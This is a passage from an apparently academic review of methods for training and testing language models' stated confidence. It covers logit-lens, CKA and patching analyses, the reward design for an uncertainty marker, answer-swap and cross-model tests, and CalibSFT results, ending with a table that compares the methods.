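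To see where the change occurs, Guo and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts an intermediate layer's hidden state into token probabilities the way the model normally converts the final layer's. This shows which confidence digit the model would give if it stopped at that layer. In the original model, right and wrong answers both ended with most of the probability on high digits. After training, the late layers shifted confidence to low digits for many wrong answers and to more moderate digits for right ones.

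Another comparison measured the KL divergence between the original and trained models' next-token distributions at each position. The divergence per token was concentrated on the confidence digit, and the label before it barely changed. Most of the total divergence was in the reasoning because it has many more tokens. The analysis cut sequences off at 512 tokens, so it may have missed some later tokens.

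Guo and colleagues then compared the hidden states themselves using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two models arrange the same examples in the same pattern. Let *X* and *Y* hold the two models' hidden states at one layer, with one row per example and the average subtracted. In its common linear form,

CKA = ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ × ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A value of 1 means that the patterns are identical apart from rotation and overall scale. For stated confidence, CKA stayed close to 1 at every layer. For the marker, it fell progressively in the late layers, although the two trained models' weights had changed by similar amounts.

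Guo and colleagues conclude that confidence training sharpens a structure the model already had. The evidence fits this conclusion, but the directions with the most variation dominate CKA, so a small change along a confidence direction can alter the stated number and leave CKA almost unchanged. None of the three comparisons identifies the source of the information, because training on topic averages could also change only the confidence digit, in the late layers, using features of the question that the original model already represented.

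Guo and colleagues' patching result appears to contradict Cacioli's. Replacing the hidden state at the confidence digit changed almost nothing, while replacing states at random reasoning positions changed much more. The patch at the digit may have come too late to affect the choice, because a model chooses the digit using the hidden state at the token before it. Guo and colleagues instead suggest that the model assembles its confidence throughout its reasoning, and they call the result suggestive.

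A predictor that reads hidden states gives another indication of how much training changes them. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, a network trained to predict correctness from one model's hidden states improved calibration and ranking when applied to DCPO models at all three training stages. With RLCR models, it did so at step 40 but less consistently later. The paper suggests that RLCR shifts the hidden states more because the model learns to write separate reasoning about its confidence. Guo and colleagues' finding that hidden states change little may therefore not hold for every response format trained with this reward.

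### What the uncertainty marker adds

The reward for the marker depends on whether the answer is right and whether the marker appears:

| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2.0 | 0.0 |

Responses with more than two markers receive a further penalty. If the model has probability *p* of being right, its expected reward is 3.5*p* with a marker and 5*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 7*p* − 2 without one. Using the marker therefore gives a higher expected reward when *p* is below 4/7, or about 57%. The model never gains by failing deliberately, because a marked attempt earns at least as much as a marked wrong answer.

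An earlier version of the reward gave 5 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one without the marker, and 1 and 0 with it, which lowers the threshold to 20%. As expected, the model trained with this reward used the marker less often, in 40.0% of responses compared with 57.5% under the final reward, and marked 61.2% of its errors compared with 76.0%.

During training, average accuracy on six sets of factual questions rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but the share of responses with a final answer line also rose, from 58.9% to 99.9%. If every response without that line was counted as wrong, accuracy among finished responses was 30.0% before training and 28.5% after, so the average gain is not evidence of better reasoning. For individual sets, the same calculation gives a rise from 50% to 56% on TriviaQA and a fall from 35% to 28% on HotpotQA.

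The marker became more useful for finding errors. The published shares imply that the original model, given the same instruction, marked 46% of its wrong answers and 3% of its right ones. After training, it marked 82% of wrong answers and 36% of right ones. A probe on the hidden states around the first marker could then predict which marked answers were wrong, with an AUROC of 0.74 in a middle layer and 0.61 in the lowest layer, which mostly reflects the words. The deeper layers therefore add information, but part of the signal is visible in the text.

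### Predicting another model's errors

If a model's confidence draws on information that only the model has, the model should predict its own errors better than an equally capable model can. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict whether each model's answers to MMLU questions were right. Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. A single predictor trained on the past answers of several models outperformed the other predictors in accuracy and AUROC, with an ECE of at most 0.02. The paper concludes that a predictor's strength matters more than whether it is judging its own answers.

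Earlier results point the same way, since models trained with Kapoor and colleagues' method or with ConfTuner could also rate other models' answers.

However, a stronger model's success does not show that the weaker one lacks self-knowledge. Qwen may know the right answer to a question that Llama gets wrong, and it can then simply mark Llama's answer as an error. To remove the difference in strength, let *A*(*i*, *j*) be the AUROC of predictor *i* on the answers of model *j*. For models Q and L, the average advantage of judging one's own answers is

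½ × [*A*(Q, Q) + *A*(L, L) − *A*(Q, L) − *A*(L, Q)]

In an invented example, Q scores 0.88 on its own answers and 0.85 on L's, while L scores 0.80 on its own and 0.79 on Q's. Q is the better predictor for both sets of answers, but the formula still gives self-prediction an advantage of 0.02.

Agreement between the models can also make self-knowledge hard to detect. If two models are both right or both wrong on 90 of 100 questions, predicting the first model's results from the second's will be correct 90 times, so evidence of self-knowledge has to come from the other ten questions.

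*Masked by Consensus* (2026) tests whether models have privileged knowledge of their own correctness, and cites evidence on both sides. In one earlier study, models fine-tuned to explain their own internal computations did so better than outside explainers. In another, models trained on their own behaviour predicted their own hypothetical choices better than other models could. But a model could have privileged access to its computations and choices and still be unable to tell whether its answer is true.

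### Removing the visible signs of difficulty

Another approach is to measure the signs of difficulty and subtract their effect. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) does this with a game in which a model either answers a question or delegates it. The study compares the model's choices with its baseline entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads probability over the possible answers.

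Let *r*(*c*, *e*) be the correlation between confidence and entropy, and let *s* be a measure of difficulty based on surface cues. The correlation that remains after controlling for *s* is

[*r*(*c*, *e*) − *r*(*c*, *s*)*r*(*e*, *s*)] / √[(1 − *r*(*c*, *s*)²)(1 − *r*(*e*, *s*)²)]

For example, suppose confidence and certainty have a correlation of 0.5, and each has a correlation of 0.6 with how easy the question looks. Controlling for how easy the question looks reduces the correlation between confidence and certainty to (0.5 − 0.36)/0.64, or about 0.22, so more than half of the original correlation came from how easy the question looks.

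In most of the study's comparisons, the decision to delegate stayed more strongly related to entropy than the confidence ratings did. Asking for a number may therefore encourage a model to guess how certain it ought to be. When the model could pass on a question instead of delegating it, its choices followed the general difficulty of the questions more closely. The calculation removes only the cues that the researchers measured, but it requires no access to hidden states and would be easy to apply to a trained model's stated confidence.

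### Swapping the answer

Another shortcut is to judge the question and ignore the answer. An answer-swap test keeps the question fixed and changes the answer the model rates. For the City of Culture question, the experimenter would ask for the model's confidence in Glasgow, then replace Glasgow with York and ask again. If the two ratings are the same, the confidence depends only on the question.

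Seo, Lim and Kim (2025), in *ADVICE*, identify this failure to consider the answer as a main cause of overconfidence. Their fine-tuning method trains the model to make its confidence depend on the answer, and they report that it substantially improves calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) uses a related design for multiple-choice questions, asking a model for its confidence in each of the four options in turn. Only one option can be right, so the four confidences should add up to 100%, but if a model stated 80% for every option, they would add up to 320%.

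The Probe-SD and RLCR studies added up a model's confidences in its different answers to one question, which resembles a swap test. The model rated answers it had sampled itself, which avoids the problem that answers from outside can be unlike the model's own.

The swap test is useful for detecting confidence ratings that don't distinguish between candidate answers, a weakness that ECE does not reveal. It can't establish or rule out self-knowledge. The model might lower its rating for York only because York is a less plausible answer, which any well-informed reader could judge. If the rating stays the same, it might still reflect how much the model knows about the subject, which is self-knowledge that applies to every answer.

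### New tasks and new ways of asking

Signs of difficulty in trivia, such as an obscure name, should not help much in mathematics. If a model's confidence remains informative on a new kind of task, that is some evidence against the shortcut of relying on such signs. *Rewarding Doubt* reports improved calibration on unseen tasks and takes this to suggest a general awareness of confidence. *CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to state its confidence both before and after reasoning, and its calibration gains in mathematics carried over to GPQA's science questions and to TriviaQA. The paper treats SimpleQA as a more extreme change that needs separate interpretation.

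A lower ECE on new tasks does not show that the confidence draws on the model's own state, because training may only have made the model more cautious. For example, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* found that three models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses before reinforcement learning, and that RLCR only partly changed this. After RLCR, Qwen3-8B's accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder problems of MinervaMath than on MATH-500, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

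Small gradients explain part of this. If the model gives one confidence value a probability of 1 − ε, the sizes of the gradients on the raw scores of all the values add up to at most 2ε. For a model that states 95% confidence in 99 out of 100 responses, this limit is 0.02, so the model learns very slowly to state anything else.

The study's remedy, CalibSFT, fine-tunes the model before reinforcement learning. It samples 50 responses to each mathematics question and, like DCPO, sets each response's target confidence halfway between the group's accuracy and the response's own outcome. Since 61% of these targets are exactly 0 or 1, it then draws the same number of training examples for each target value. The loss covers the confidence in every response, but it covers the reasoning and answer only in correct responses.

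With these mixed labels, a proper scoring rule would give the model its best expected score when it states its true success rate on each question. The proof of this does not cover the training loss, which is cross-entropy on the confidence tokens. It also does not cover the balanced sampling, which the study checks experimentally.

The next table shows results for Qwen3-8B, averaged over eight sets of mathematics problems and eight sets of other questions. All the confidence training used mathematics.

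| Training | Maths AUROC | Maths ECE | Other AUROC | Other ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.719 | 0.344 | 0.657 | 0.469 |
| CalibSFT | 0.799 | 0.142 | 0.612 | 0.255 |
| RLCR | 0.824 | 0.145 | 0.694 | 0.312 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.863 | 0.086 | 0.713 | 0.182 |
| DCPO | 0.782 | 0.122 | 0.681 | 0.324 |
| CalibSFT, then DCPO | 0.851 | 0.104 | 0.728 | 0.173 |

Outside mathematics, CalibSFT alone nearly halved ECE but lowered AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612. The model became more cautious on these questions but worse at identifying its errors. RLCR improved both measures, and combining the two methods improved them further. Across five reinforcement learning methods, starting from CalibSFT raised AUROC on these questions by 0.01 to 0.05, a much less striking improvement than the fall in ECE.

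The study also reports that CalibSFT brings average confidence on each question set closer to accuracy on that set. For RLCR outside mathematics, the correlation between the two rose from 0.51 to 0.73 over eight sets. This is useful, but a model would also show it if it had only learned which kinds of question are hard.

Confidence may not mean the same thing across all tasks. *Confidence is Not Universal* found two incompatible families of tasks. Among reasoning tasks, confidence training carried over from one task to another and often preserved or improved accuracy. It also encouraged the model to check its work, as in the earlier experiments by Jang and colleagues. Confidence has a different meaning in the other family, which includes retrieval and copying tasks, so a single method of training confidence for all tasks failed.

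Trained confidence may fail to transfer because the internal signal differs between tasks, so a failure does not prove that the model learned a shortcut. Kale trained probes on one of three domains (factual recall, logic or mathematics) and tested them on another, and the calibration gains were highly inconsistent. By contrast, the predictor in *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* reached an AUROC of 0.726 on factual questions after training on mathematics, while the methods it was compared with reached 0.624 to 0.667. If probes with direct access to the hidden states transfer unevenly, trained confidence is likely to do so too.

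Changing the format of the question while keeping the subject avoids this complication. A model that consults an internal estimate when it states a percentage should also be better at choosing which of two questions it is more likely to answer correctly. In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025), the gains from fine-tuning carried over to new subjects but not between these two formats. By contrast, *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* found that training Llama-3.1-8B only to answer or delegate also improved its stated confidence, although the training labels contained no percentages. A learned habit of writing lower numbers would not easily explain this second result, but a learned sense of question difficulty could.

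### Which methods have faced which tests

In the table below, a dash means a method's main published results do not include the test. No method has results in every column, and the largest gap is in the cross-model column. The results for PT-CSFT and Probe-SD lack a comparison with a copy of the model trained on estimates from a classifier that reads only the question and answer.

| Method | Patching or localisation | Shuffled or random labels | Another model's answers | Answer swap | New questions or tasks |
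|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cacioli's sampled-accuracy training | – | AUROC falls to chance | – | – | Small AUROC gain on MMLU |
| CSFT | – | Most of the ECE gain remains; AUROC not given | – | – | Harder mathematics; AUROC rises in one of two models |
| Kapoor and colleagues' method | – | – | Can rate them | – | AUROC rises on programming |
| ConfTuner | – | – | Rates GPT-4o's answers | – | Average AUROC rises |
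| Probe-SD | – | – | – | Indirect; totals of 138% | AUROC rises on other trivia and on mathematics |
| PT-CSFT | Patching works in both directions | – | – | – | AUROC of 0.757 and 0.834 on other trivia |
| RLCR | – | – | – | Indirect; totals near 100% on familiar questions | AUROC rises on six other sets |
| Guo and colleagues' stated confidence | Change centred on the digit; patching it has little effect | – | – | – | Factual questions only |
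| Guo and colleagues' marker | Wider change in late layers | – | – | – | Factual questions only |
| ADVICE | – | – | – | Trains confidence to depend on the answer | – |
| CalibSFT alone | – | – | – | – | ECE improves, AUROC falls |
| CalibSFT with reinforcement learning | – | – | – | – | Both improve |
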